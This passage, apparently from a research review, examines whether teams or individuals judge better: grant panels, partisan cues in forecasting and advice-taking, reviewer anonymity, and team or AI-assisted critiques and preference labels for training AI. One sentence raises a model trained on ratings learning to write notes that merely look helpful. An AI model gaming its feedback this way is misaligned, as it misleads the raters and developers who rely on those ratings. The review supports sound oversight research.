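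### One panel's consensus against another's

A consensus is less useful if a different group would have reached a different one. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reviews three controlled experiments, each with several panels of scientists judging the same grant applications (Obrecht and colleagues, 2007; Fogelholm and colleagues, 2012; Pier and colleagues, 2017). In all three, panels agreed with each other less after discussion than individual reviewers had beforehand. Hofer and colleagues (2000) reached a similar conclusion about doctors who reviewed the quality of hospital care.

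Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, with 0 for chance agreement. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.665 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Discussion brought reviewers in the same panel close to a shared judgement, but an applicant's result would still have depended on which panel read the application.

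Those panels did worse than simple averaging should have done. If the agreement between two individual reviewers is $r$, the expected agreement between the averages of two separate sets of $k$ reviewers is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r$ = 0.084 and three reviewers in each set, the formula gives about 0.22. That is still poor, but better than the −0.05 that the panels reached through discussion. The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, and discussion within a panel removes that independence.

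Part of the explanation may be that members of each panel agreed on how to score without agreeing on what makes an application good. Pier and colleagues found that scores shifted when members commented on each other's scoring habits, for instance by pointing out that someone's written comments were harsher than their score. Each panel could settle on its own standard this way. The applications were also all strong enough to have eventually won funding, so there were few real differences in quality to detect, which would have kept agreement low with or without discussion.

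Relation extraction has rules that different groups can apply in the same way, so their conclusions should diverge less. Schaekermann and colleagues could test this, because they had up to 16 groups discuss the same text and published the resulting labels. Krause and colleagues used only one panel of three specialists for the eye images, so nobody knows how far a second panel would have agreed. Those specialists had to refine the official definitions to settle borderline cases, and another three might have refined them differently. A developer who pays for discussion can check how far teams agree by giving the same sample of items to two separate teams and comparing their final labels.

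## Does showing who people are harm joint judgement elsewhere?

Most of the raters in these labelling experiments were strangers online who knew each other only by their arguments. Colleagues often also know each other's names, job titles or politics. In the note-writing experiment, party labels removed most of the gain from working together. Other researchers have varied what people know about each other in tasks from reading a chart to reviewing scientific papers. They often found that this information did some harm, but the harm tends to be smaller and less consistent than the best-known result suggests.

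### Party logos and political labels beside a climate chart

In 2013, NASA released a graph showing that Arctic sea ice had fallen steeply over the years but had risen at the last point. Many people, especially conservatives, concluded that the ice was growing. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, showed the graph to 2,400 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, and asked them to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. A forecast had the right direction if it was below the last point on the graph.

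Everyone answered three times and earned more the closer they came to NASA's projection. Some worked alone. The others joined networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, where each person saw the average answer of four others before answering again but couldn't talk or give reasons. In 12 networks, people saw only this average. In another 12, they also saw the logos of the Democratic and Republican parties. In 12 more, they saw the four others' usernames and whether each was liberal or conservative.

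The logos were a reminder of party politics but gave no information about anyone in the network. The labels identified people's politics, but participants couldn't tell who had given which answer because the screen still showed only the average.

Before seeing anyone else's answer, about 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals had the direction right. Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* that these shares rose to 88% and 86% in the networks without party cues. People who worked alone improved by only three to five percentage points.

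Both cues reduced this benefit. Centola told Sloane that with the logos on screen, "all the social learning effects disappeared". Akpan (2018), in *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts*, calls the learning "nonexistent" in networks where people could see each other's leanings.

The researchers' supplementary results are more mixed. They also measured how far each forecast was from NASA's projection, in millions of square kilometres of ice. By this measure, people improved with or without the cues:

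| | Fall in average error, conservatives | Fall in average error, liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Network, no party cue | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Network, party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Network, political labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Conservatives' error fell by almost the same amount in all three kinds of network (0.57, 0.56 and 0.57). Guilbeault and colleagues stress that only the networks without cues helped conservatives significantly more than working alone did (*p* = 0.05, compared with 0.12 for each cue), but these falls leave hardly any difference between the networks to explain. Liberals' error fell most when they could see each other's politics, although the average fall without cues is lowered by one network in which their error rose (the median fall without cues was 0.35).

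The two measures can disagree because someone can lower a forecast considerably and still predict more ice than the last point on the graph. The cues may have mainly affected whether people switched between predicting more ice and predicting less ice than that point, a distinction that also separates the two sides of a political argument.

Another weakness is that the researchers didn't randomly assign people to networks with or without cues. They ran the three kinds of network in separate periods over about a year, and within each period they randomly assigned people to a network or to work alone. First answers didn't differ significantly between the conditions, which makes a serious imbalance less likely.

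A follow-up with 677 people avoided this problem. Each person saw four individual answers that the researchers had made up, two predicting more ice and two predicting less. A random half of the participants saw the "more ice" answers labelled as conservative and the "less ice" answers labelled as liberal. Without labels, conservatives who changed the direction of their prediction mostly changed to the right one (*p* = 0.02). With labels, their improvement could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). Liberals improved either way. The researchers don't report a direct test of whether the labels changed how much conservatives learned, so this is only modest support for their main result.

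The study also included ten networks in which everyone had the same politics and nobody saw a party cue. In these networks, 71% of conservatives ended with the right direction, compared with 88% in the mixed networks (*p* = 0.02). Liberals did about equally well in both. Hiding people's politics was evidently not enough for conservatives if few of the people around them had read the graph correctly. This result fits the advice from the note-writing experiment to match people with different views without telling them so, but it comes from a single question on which one side was more often right.

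### Political agreement and advice about shapes

Raters often judge AI outputs that have nothing to do with politics, such as computer code. Their political views could still matter if people who share politics also trust each other on unrelated subjects. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested this by asking people to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule determined which shapes were blaps, so participants could not become good at the task and had a strong reason to seek advice.

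Participants first alternated between shapes and political statements, such as whether a lower voting age would interest young people in politics. After each answer, they saw how one of four advisers had answered. They believed the advisers were earlier participants, but all four were computer programs. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one adviser was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, which is no better than guessing.

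Participants then judged 120 new shapes. For each one they made a guess, chose which of two advisers to consult and could change their answer afterwards. They expected a bonus for doing well. The table gives the results of the original experiment, followed by those of a repetition with new participants:

| Adviser | Share of choices | Rated competence with shapes (0–100) | Answers changed when the adviser disagreed |
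|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Opposed, 80% accurate | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

People consulted the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate opponent, though the difference was significant only in the original experiment (*p* = 0.038) and not in the repetition (*p* = 0.11). In both experiments, they also rated the guesser as more competent with shapes. But when they did consult the accurate opponent, they changed their answers at least as often as after consulting the guesser. Political agreement therefore had a clearer effect on whom people consulted than on whether they changed their answers afterwards.

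The cost of these choices is easy to estimate. At least one accurate adviser was available in five of the six possible pairings, so someone who always picked the more accurate adviser would consult an accurate one 83% of the time. Participants in the original experiment did so 57% of the time. If they had followed every piece of advice, they would have been right on

$$0.57 \times 0.8 + 0.43 \times 0.5 \approx 67\%$$

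of the shapes, compared with 75% for the ideal chooser and 65% for someone who picked advisers at random. Participants had seen each adviser judge 20 shapes and still gained little from that record.

Marks and colleagues may have overestimated the influence of politics because of how they selected participants. They let people choose advisers only if those people could reliably identify which advisers were more similar to them, a rule that excluded 57 of 154 people in the original experiment and 85 of 186 in the repetition. They did not similarly test whether people had noticed which advisers were good at shapes. The remaining participants were therefore unusually aware of political agreement, but not necessarily of accuracy.

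Participants in this experiment worked out the advisers' politics from the opinions the advisers expressed, not from party labels, so removing labels may not help if raters reveal their views in conversation. However, a rater can often check a colleague's advice about code by running the code, while participants had no way to check whether a shape was a blap.

### How much do people discount the other party?

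Robbett, Colón and Matthews (2022), in *Partisan Political Beliefs and Social Learning*, asked 1,140 Democrats and Republicans true-or-false questions about political facts. Before answering, participants could choose to see either how five other people had answered or a computer's answer that had a stated chance of being right. When the computer was right only 55% of the time, most participants preferred the answers of their own party's members, or of people described only as "participants", to the computer's. Fewer than 40% wanted to see their opponents' answers. Participants who saw opponents' answers also followed them less often.

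The unlabelled "participants" resemble a partner whose party is hidden. People asked them about as often as they asked members of their own party (*p* = 0.79), and the difference in how often they followed the two groups could be due to chance. The labels thus reduced trust in opponents without clearly raising trust in allies, which could help explain why they harmed mixed pairs in the note-writing experiment.

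Distrusting opponents didn't make people less accurate here. When the computer was unreliable, participants did no better than an earlier group who had answered without help, whichever party's answers were available. Ignoring a partner does harm only if the partner has something useful to contribute, and here the partners contributed only a count of five votes, without reasons, on questions the researchers had chosen because the parties differed on them.

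The discount can also be very small. In *Partisan biases in social information use* (Molleman, Gradassi and colleagues, 2021), 221 Democrats and Republicans predicted how 100 votes would split between the parties in each of 20 states, a week before the 2020 US election. Participants then saw another person's prediction and party, and could revise their own prediction. On average they moved 29% of the way towards the other person's.

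Participants moved their predictions significantly further towards the other person's when that person belonged to their own party (*p* = 0.005). Most of this difference came from Republicans, who closed 3.3 percentage points more of the gap when the other person was a Republican than when they were a Democrat. Democrats showed no significant difference. The researchers usually kept the two predictions about 16 votes apart, so the Republicans' extra movement was only about half a vote in 100.

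In *A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2026), party labels barely changed where people placed a political statement on a scale from liberal to conservative, or how much they agreed with it. Each of 508 Americans saw 30 statements, and a randomly chosen group saw every statement introduced with the speaker's party, as in "A Democrat says". An earlier sample of 296 people gave similar results.

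If people always marked down whatever an opponent said, the labels should have lowered agreement across party lines. But Sabin-Miller and colleagues attributed every liberal statement to a Democrat and every conservative one to a Republican, so readers could usually guess the party without the label. Attributing the same statement to a Democrat for some readers and a Republican for others would better test whether labels bias individual judgement. A label could matter more when a partner suggests something politically neutral, such as adding a source. Participants also worked alone, so the experiment couldn't detect any effect of labels on how two people work together.

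### Reviewers who could see each other's names

A name can reveal professional rank, which may affect a discussion even when nobody knows anyone's politics. Rastogi and colleagues studied this at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They randomly divided 701 submitted papers and their reviewers into two groups, and only in one group could reviewers of the same paper see each other's names. Usually three or four people reviewed each paper separately, discussed it in typed posts, and could then change their scores. A meta-reviewer, who acts much like a journal editor, could see the names in both groups.

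The researchers counted professors and other professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. For each paper with both senior and junior reviewers, they identified whose score before the discussion was closest to the final decision, meaning the highest score if the conference accepted the paper and the lowest if it rejected it.

| Closest score before discussion | Names hidden | Names shown |
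|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewer | 96 papers (40%) | 122 papers (50%) |
| Junior reviewer | 70 papers (29%) | 60 papers (25%) |
| Tie between senior and junior | 76 papers (31%) | 60 papers (25%) |

The researchers gave each paper 1 point if a senior reviewer was closest to the decision, −1 if a junior reviewer was and 0 for a tie. The average was 0.26 with names shown and 0.11 with names hidden (*p* = 0.04), so decisions followed senior reviewers more closely when their colleagues could see who they were.

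The evidence for this is not strong. The trial addressed several questions, and this *p*-value would not remain significant after correcting for even two tests. Each person also reviewed about four papers, so the papers were not fully independent. Senior reviewers happened to handle 63% of the reviews in the group with names shown, compared with 60% in the other group. This alone would make a senior reviewer's score the closest a little more often, though probably not often enough to explain the whole difference.

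Rastogi and colleagues describe the senior reviewers' influence as "undue", but they did not measure whether the decisions were better or worse. The share of papers accepted was almost the same in both groups, at about 36%. Senior reviewers may have deserved extra weight because they knew more, or they may have won arguments they should have lost. We would need an independent judgement of the papers to tell which.

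Reviewers posted slightly less when they could see each other's names, averaging 0.46 posts per paper instead of 0.53 (*p* = 0.051). Politeness hardly differed, at 3.71 and 3.73 on a five-point scale. A small language model scored the posts for politeness, and because its repeated scores for the same post agreed only moderately, the researchers averaged 60 scores for each. The meta-reviewer could identify everyone in both groups, which may have kept reviewers polite even when their colleagues could not identify them.

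There is less evidence about gender in such discussions. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2020) in which reviewers saw scores from fictitious colleagues. Women changed their own scores 13% more often than men, and the difference was larger in male-dominated fields. Women's first judgements could therefore count for less in a discussion even if nobody dismissed their arguments. But the experiment compared reviewers by their own gender, so it doesn't show what happens when people learn a partner's gender.

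### Discounting, deference, silence and effort

Knowing a partner's identity could lead people to discount the partner's advice, defer to the partner's status, keep disagreements to themselves or put in less effort. More than one of these effects could occur at once, and different ones may apply in different settings.

Discounting opponents' views has the most direct support. People consulted political opponents less often about shapes and political facts, and Republicans gave Democrats' election forecasts slightly less weight. Discounting may also explain why conservatives learned less in the climate follow-up when they saw which answers came from liberals. But it doesn't easily explain any harm from party logos, which didn't identify anyone, or from labels in same-party pairs.

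Both of those results fit better with the possibility that a reminder of party makes people treat a factual task as a political one, even among allies. Dannagal Young, a communications psychologist quoted by Akpan, argues that people reminded of their party identity think as partisans first. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and Guilbeault and colleagues say their own results are compatible with several psychological explanations.

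Deference to status fits the reviewer trial best. The meta-reviewers knew everyone's seniority in both groups, so their own respect for rank can't easily explain the difference between the groups. Reviewers may have yielded to senior colleagues, or senior reviewers may have argued with more authority once their names were visible. Rastogi and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) that found no sign that reviewers followed whoever spoke first, which makes it less likely that reviewers go along with any strong opinion.

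Status explains less about party labels, since neither party outranks the other. People might still defer to members of their own party. In Robbett and colleagues' experiment, when participants saw most of their fellow partisans give an answer that was both wrong and unfavourable to their party, they gave the same answer about two thirds of the time. This resembles the easy agreement that may have harmed same-party pairs, but people followed participants whose party was not shown almost as readily.

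Junior reviewers wrote 0.57 posts per paper with names shown and 0.58 with names hidden, so there is little sign that visible names made them withhold disagreement. In a survey after the trial, reviewers who could see names felt no less comfortable expressing their opinions. Neither result rules out self-censorship, because a junior reviewer can write a post without mentioning an objection, and fewer than a quarter of reviewers answered the survey. In the note-writing experiment, partners who saw party labels disagreed about as often as those who didn't.

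Withholding can't explain the results for the climate chart or the shapes, because participants answered privately and had no discussion.

Some of the evidence from discussions is consistent with people making less effort when identities are shown. Senior reviewers accounted for nearly all of the drop in posts, from 0.49 per paper with names hidden to 0.40 with names shown. Pairs who saw party labels also wrote shorter notes. But senior reviewers may have posted less because showing their names gave them more influence, so they needed fewer posts to persuade others. Reviewers' opinions of their colleagues' effort did not differ significantly between the two groups. To separate effort from influence, researchers could record how long people spend reading and whether they check sources.

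### The case for showing identity

The best argument for showing identity is that some people know more than others and their confidence alone may not reveal it, as in the experiments on pairs of unequal ability. Knowing that a colleague has worked on a method for ten years could help a reviewer decide when to defer to them. Some reviewers in Rastogi and colleagues' survey made a similar argument and added that junior reviewers can learn from senior ones if they know who the senior reviewers are.

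People can judge a partner's expertise from a record on similar tasks without learning the partner's name, rank or politics. The shape-sorting experiment suggests that such a record helps, since participants consulted accurate advisers more often than inaccurate ones. It also suggests that political agreement can distract people from the record. Showing the record while hiding the politics might therefore work better than showing or hiding both.

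Accountability is a second reason to show names. People may work harder and behave better if colleagues can praise or blame them for what they write. Rastogi and colleagues cite older experiments in which anonymity made people more impulsive and self-centred. But in their own trial, showing names did not increase the number of posts or make them more polite. The organisers could identify everyone in both groups, so the trial supports hiding names from fellow reviewers more than complete anonymity. Organisers who know who wrote what can still act on careless or abusive work.

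Showing reviewers each other's names can prevent some kinds of dishonesty and make others easier. Of 167 people who answered the survey question, 12 said they had experienced dishonest behaviour, mostly at other conferences, because reviewers could see each other's identities. Some described reviewers telling a paper's authors who the other reviewers were, and the authors then pressing for a favourable review. But one respondent argued that a reviewer with a hidden interest in a paper could manipulate an anonymous discussion more easily.

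Molleman and colleagues suggest that a shared affiliation can also make a correction more persuasive, because members of a group that holds a false belief may be more willing to accept the truth from someone on their own side. They therefore recommend emphasising the group identity of knowledgeable members to spread accurate information within a group, and playing down identities when information has to pass between groups. An organiser who follows this advice has to know in advance who is right, which is seldom possible when people are working together to find the answer.

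Respondents to the survey only weakly preferred hiding names. On a scale from −2 (strongly prefer names shown) to 2 (strongly prefer names hidden), the average was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.56. Respondents rated feeling safe to express an opinion as most important and knowing colleagues' backgrounds as among the least important. Some proposed revealing names only after the discussion. Reviewers would then argue without knowing each other's rank but could still earn credit for careful work. However, those who expected to be named might be just as cautious as if their names had been visible from the start.

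## Would teams write better critiques of AI outputs?

No published experiment seems to have compared teams' and individuals' critiques of the same AI outputs, let alone varied what teammates knew about each other. The case for teams therefore has to rest on related tasks, such as reviewing scientific papers. Reviewers write down what is wrong with a paper and then discuss it, much as a team of raters could do with an AI response.

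The closest example to team critique is X's system for revising AI-written notes using contributors' suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed every such note from the system's first three months, a total of 19,146 versions covering 10,600 posts, with about 10,500 written suggestions. Several people could criticise the same draft, but they addressed the AI system, not each other.

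The last version of a note scored higher than the first on X's measure of helpfulness (*p* < 0.001). Some of that rise may be due to chance, because the system replaces low-scoring notes more readily, and a score that is low partly by chance tends to rise the next time. The versions also had largely different raters, since only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

A high adoption rate didn't always go with a clear improvement in the notes. The system used 38% of the criticisms of sources but only 1% of the personal value judgements. Yet across 285 revisions, the improvement that went with criticisms of sources could easily be due to chance. Notes improved significantly when an adopted suggestion disputed the draft's main claim, concerned Community Notes' own policies or edited the wording. Suggestions from people with politically extreme rating records went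 with slightly smaller improvements, but this doesn't show how a partner would react to a label.

Only 1.8% of these collaborative notes were shown publicly, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of other AI notes. This is weak evidence against having many critics, because a typical collaborative note had only five raters, the minimum for a score, and 77% of the posts had no other kind of note. The more serious problem is that nobody randomly assigned drafts to one critic or several, so we can't tell from the data what a second critic adds.

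### From notes to critiques

Fact-checking notes and critiques of AI responses are both short texts that point out faults in another text, and both are more convincing when they cite a source. Some of the ways a partner improves a note, such as spotting an unsupported phrase, should therefore improve a critique too. But the half-point gain from writing in pairs was in how helpful readers found the notes, whereas a training critique is useful if the model that learns from it improves.

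Writing notes on X and critiquing AI outputs also take different skills. A note has to fit into 280 characters, so partners must choose between their points, and a second opinion may help them choose well, whereas a critique usually has room for everything both people noticed. A note must also persuade readers who may dislike being corrected, so a mixed pair has reason to remove anything that sounds partisan. A model won't dislike being corrected, so a polite tone matters much less in a critique. Small factual errors can matter more in a critique than in a note, because a model learns from errors that readers may overlook.

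Party labels might harm critiques of code less than critiques of answers about immigration, because partners can test the code. Nobody has studied the labels' effect on either kind of critique.

### Which critiques improve a model?

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what matters in a critique by deliberately damaging good ones in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. Their raters had experience in film-making, game capture or similar work. Each rater watched a short video, read an AI model's description of it and wrote a critique. The model rewrote the description in response, and the rater revised the critique until the new description was right. A second person, promoted from among the best raters, then checked the result and corrected any errors.

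The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, to spoil the critiques in three ways. It made some inaccurate by adding a false point or replacing a true one, and others incomplete by deleting a needed correction. It made the rest unconstructive by removing the remedy, so that a critique no longer gave the right colour of a man's clothes, only the fact that the stated colour was wrong. The researchers then trained the same model on each version:

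| Critiques used in training | Quality of descriptions | Picks the better of two descriptions | Quality of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by a second person | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Not checked | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| None (correct descriptions only) | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |

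The quality scores measure how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Guessing would pick the better description half the time.

Inaccurate critiques did the most damage. The model trained on them described videos no better than one trained on correct descriptions without critiques, and it was slightly worse than chance at choosing between descriptions. The exact ranking of the three faults is less certain, because one false point and one missing correction are not equally severe.

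The first two rows are the best evidence so far that a second person can make critiques more useful for training. Checking raised the model's accuracy at picking the better description by almost 17 percentage points. But the test material came from the same checked process, which favored the model trained on checked critiques. The researchers also didn't test whether having the reviewers critique more videos instead would have helped more. And the second person corrected the first rather than discussing the critique as an equal, although raters could see the corrections and appeal to the researchers.

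Misleading critiques can be worse than none, but the evidence for this is narrow. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a small language model criticise the answers of a larger one, which then revised them. The larger model made up to 16 attempts at each question and got credit if any was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it succeeded on 83.8% without critiques and 90.4% with them. When the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, success fell to 83.3%.

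That is one question fewer than with no critiques. The 13-question gap with only four attempts is more convincing. But on a test of following instructions, even the worst critiques led to better results than none (88.0% against 77.8%). A likely reason is that only the answers with critiques were revised, so the comparison mixes the value of a critique with the value of a second attempt, as the note-writing experiment did. The critics were also models, and people may mislead in other ways.

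### Merging lists or discussing them

Since both missing flaws and false objections make a critique less useful, a team's effect on each matters separately. Suppose two raters each find 60% of the flaws in a response. If they work independently, both miss a given flaw with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, so together they find

$$1-(1-0.6)^2 = 84\%$$

A developer can get all of this by merging the raters' lists, without the raters having to meet. For *CriticEval* (2024), a test of how well language models write critiques, raters wrote critiques and a supervisor then summarised them.

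It is optimistic to assume that raters miss flaws independently, because some flaws are hard for everyone. If half the flaws are obvious and half are subtle, and each of two raters finds 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, each rater still finds 60% on average. Together they find 99% of the obvious flaws and 51% of the subtle ones, or 75% overall.

Real raters can overlap surprisingly little. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same AI-written summaries. By the more lenient of two measures, the second person's marks matched 38% of the first person's, and the first person's matched 31% of the second's. If every mark was a real error and the two worked independently, these shares would estimate how many errors each person finds. Together they would then find

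$$1-(1-0.38)(1-0.31) \approx 57\%$$

But little overlap could also mean that many of the marks were false objections or matters of taste, in which case merging the lists could do harm instead of helping.

False objections are where discussion has something of its own to contribute. Suppose the response has ten flaws, and each rater also raises two false objections that the other doesn't share:

| Critique | Real flaws listed | False objections | Share of objections that are right |
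|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's list | 6.0 | 2 | 75% |
| Both lists merged | 8.4 | 4 | 68% |
| Only points both raters found alone | 3.6 | 0 | 100% |
| Merged list after discussion (assumed) | 8.0 | 1 | 89% |

Merging the raters' lists finds more flaws but leaves a larger share of false objections. Keeping only the points on both lists removes the false objections, but also more than half of the real ones. The last row assumes that the raters drop three of the four false objections and a few real ones after a discussion. Nobody has measured those numbers for AI outputs, but they are plausible if confirming a flaw that a partner points out is easier than finding it. Partners could also settle contradictions, such as one rater calling a summary too long and the other complaining that it leaves out the fee.

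A third person could do some of this without any discussion. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a chain of critiques with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 exam questions in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. One person read two other people's answers, wrote a critique comparing their reasoning, and gave an answer. Another person read two such critiques and the original answers, then decided on an answer.

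On school mathematics, the last person in the chain was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for people answering alone. But a majority vote over five separate answers, which took about as much work as the chain, was right 81.8% of the time. On the other four sets, the chain beat the vote by only two to five percentage points, or about one to three questions. Its lead shrank to between zero and four points against a majority vote among first-stage critics, again with equal effort. Reading other people's reasons therefore helped, but the second round of critiques added little. A live discussion would be worth organising only if it beat a vote among first-stage critics, which is easier to run.

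### A human partner or an AI one?

A language model can also supply the second list. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters who worked alone found something to criticise in 54% of a model's answers. When they also had critiques from a model, they found something to criticise in 78% and took hardly any longer.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, partly on programs that people had inserted subtle bugs into. The human critics had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. But for code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

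In the human-AI teams, a person received the model's critique and could keep, delete, edit or add comments. People often deleted comments but seldom added any. The resulting critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented or petty faults than the model's critiques, but more than human ones. So the model found most of the problems, and the person mainly removed false objections, as discussion would in a human team.

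McAleese and colleagues also had a second person check answers that one rater had called flawless, with or without a critique from CriticGPT. Without a critique, the second person found a serious problem in 6% of the answers. With one, the figure was 24%, but this covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already flagged a problem. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all the answers, those problems would also amount to 6% of the total. These figures therefore don't show how much more an AI partner finds than a human one.

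Nobody appears to have randomly assigned critics of AI outputs to work with a human or an AI partner, so the evidence comes from separate studies. Wen and colleagues gave participants hard mathematics questions. They were right 44% of the time working alone and 69% of the time after comparing two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, a model well behind current ones. The model's own answers were right 63% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the model, but people still added a little.

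AI critics also still have some weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a current model, but its critiques produced a worse video model than even unchecked human critiques did. In October 2026, *Beyond Imitation* reported that AI systems for reviewing papers struggled to find contradictions planted in the text. The contradictions should have been fairly easy to notice, because human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the sentences around them.

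An AI partner is always available and has no party affiliation. But McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may introduce new and consistent biases, much like the systematic faults in AI labels. This is a reason to pay for some human pairs, whose mistakes would vary more, even if AI-assisted critiques are better on average.

Teams are easier to pay for if training needs few critiques. When Ye and Benton trained their reward model on full written feedback, the small story-writing model achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than were needed when training directly on the expert's scores. If the saving is similar with human experts, having a second person work on every critique would be a modest expense.

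### Language models that write Community Notes

Language models now write many of the notes on Community Notes and learn from people's ratings of them, so those ratings are a form of feedback on AI outputs. From September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of AI-written notes were shown publicly, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The AI notes may not have been better, because AI writers worked from lists of posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post.

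Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones. X showed the public 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. But on posts that had both kinds, two thirds of the human notes had come first, and early notes collect more ratings, which X's scoring method rewards. When the researchers compared notes on the same posts, counting only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18, *p* = 0.010).

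On a helpfulness scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), AI notes led by about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but by only 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The AI notes were nine words longer on average and had more links. If length and links raised ratings as much on X as they did with partisan raters in the note-writing experiment, they would add a little over half a point out of ten, or roughly half of the lead among neutral raters. Comparing two different scales this way is crude, but it suggests that part of the lead could come from the notes' appearance.

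Of the raters who found fault with an AI note, 37% called it unnecessary, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the AI writer had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. A human partner could help here, because recognising a joke depends more on a sense of how people talk than on a search for sources. The same skill matters when a critic decides whether an AI response missed what the user meant.

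Miller and colleagues describe how X went further and gave a version of its Grok model additional training on what contributors had found helpful in earlier notes. Another customised model rejects drafts that seem likely to fail, and a simpler one deletes published notes after poor early ratings. In June 2026, the whole system wrote 41% of proposed notes and used only 22% of contributors' ratings. Miller and colleagues evaluated these parts together, so it is unclear how much the training improved the notes themselves.

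A model trained on ratings may learn to write notes that look helpful without being helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes a reward model that predicts how several types of user would rate a note, instead of a single overall verdict. This is a partial safeguard, because it would give low scores to notes that please only one side but not to padded notes that please everyone.

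X estimates each contributor's leaning from past ratings and accounts for it when combining votes, without displaying it. A developer could likewise record raters' affiliations to check that a critique convinces people on both sides, without showing partners each other's affiliations.

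## Would teams give better preference labels?

A preference label records a single choice, so unlike a critique, it can't combine what two raters noticed. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people give better preference labels after a discussion than alone.

Some developers let their raters talk to each other. The raters who compared responses for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, discussed ambiguous cases in a shared chat channel. The developers report that this helped align standards across raters and languages, but they had no comparison group without the channel.

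The closest thing to a test is *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study in which 44 Americans rated how appropriate a chatbot's responses were on a seven-point scale. Participants then discussed the same responses in moderated video groups of four to six people and rated them again without seeing each other's ratings. But the researchers used the discussions to write 38 rules for chatbots, not to find out whether the second ratings were better, and nobody rated the responses twice without a discussion. Participants also judged one conversation at a time instead of choosing between two responses. Each participant earned $150 for judging six to nine conversations, or about $17 to $25 per conversation, which is more than most ordinary preference labels cost.

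Larger events have dealt with principles instead of particular responses. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed one from 2023 in which 1,529 people from four countries deliberated on how generative AI should treat its users. Another 1,094 people answered the survey twice without deliberating. The researchers measured how often two people swapped order, so that the one who had favoured a proposal more came to favour it less than the other. By their figures, this happened to about 34% of pairs after deliberation and 31% without it (medians over 44questions). Answering the survey again therefore changed people's relative positions almost as much as deliberation did. Participants in the deliberation had also read briefings and heard experts, so the discussions may not explain all of the difference.

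A second look can also raise agreement. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), raters did three tasks twice and agreed more the second time on all three. In a film-rating task, for example, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.82 to 0.89.

### What the developer wants from a label

The value of a team's answer depends on what the label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge, supply evidence about some question, or hold authority to decide how a model should behave.

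OpenAI gave its raters the first role when it developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and favoured applicants who agreed with them. If two raters disagree about whether a response is too chatty, talking may remind them of a guideline, but they may also settle on the same wrong guess. Asking the designers would be more reliable. Consensus does little harm in this role, because a rater who departs from the designers' wishes is mistaken.

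Raters who supply evidence may be judging a fact, such as whether a response gives the right dose of a medicine. Discussion can help most with these judgments, as it did in the experiments on labels with known answers, because a rater who has looked up the dose can show it to the others.

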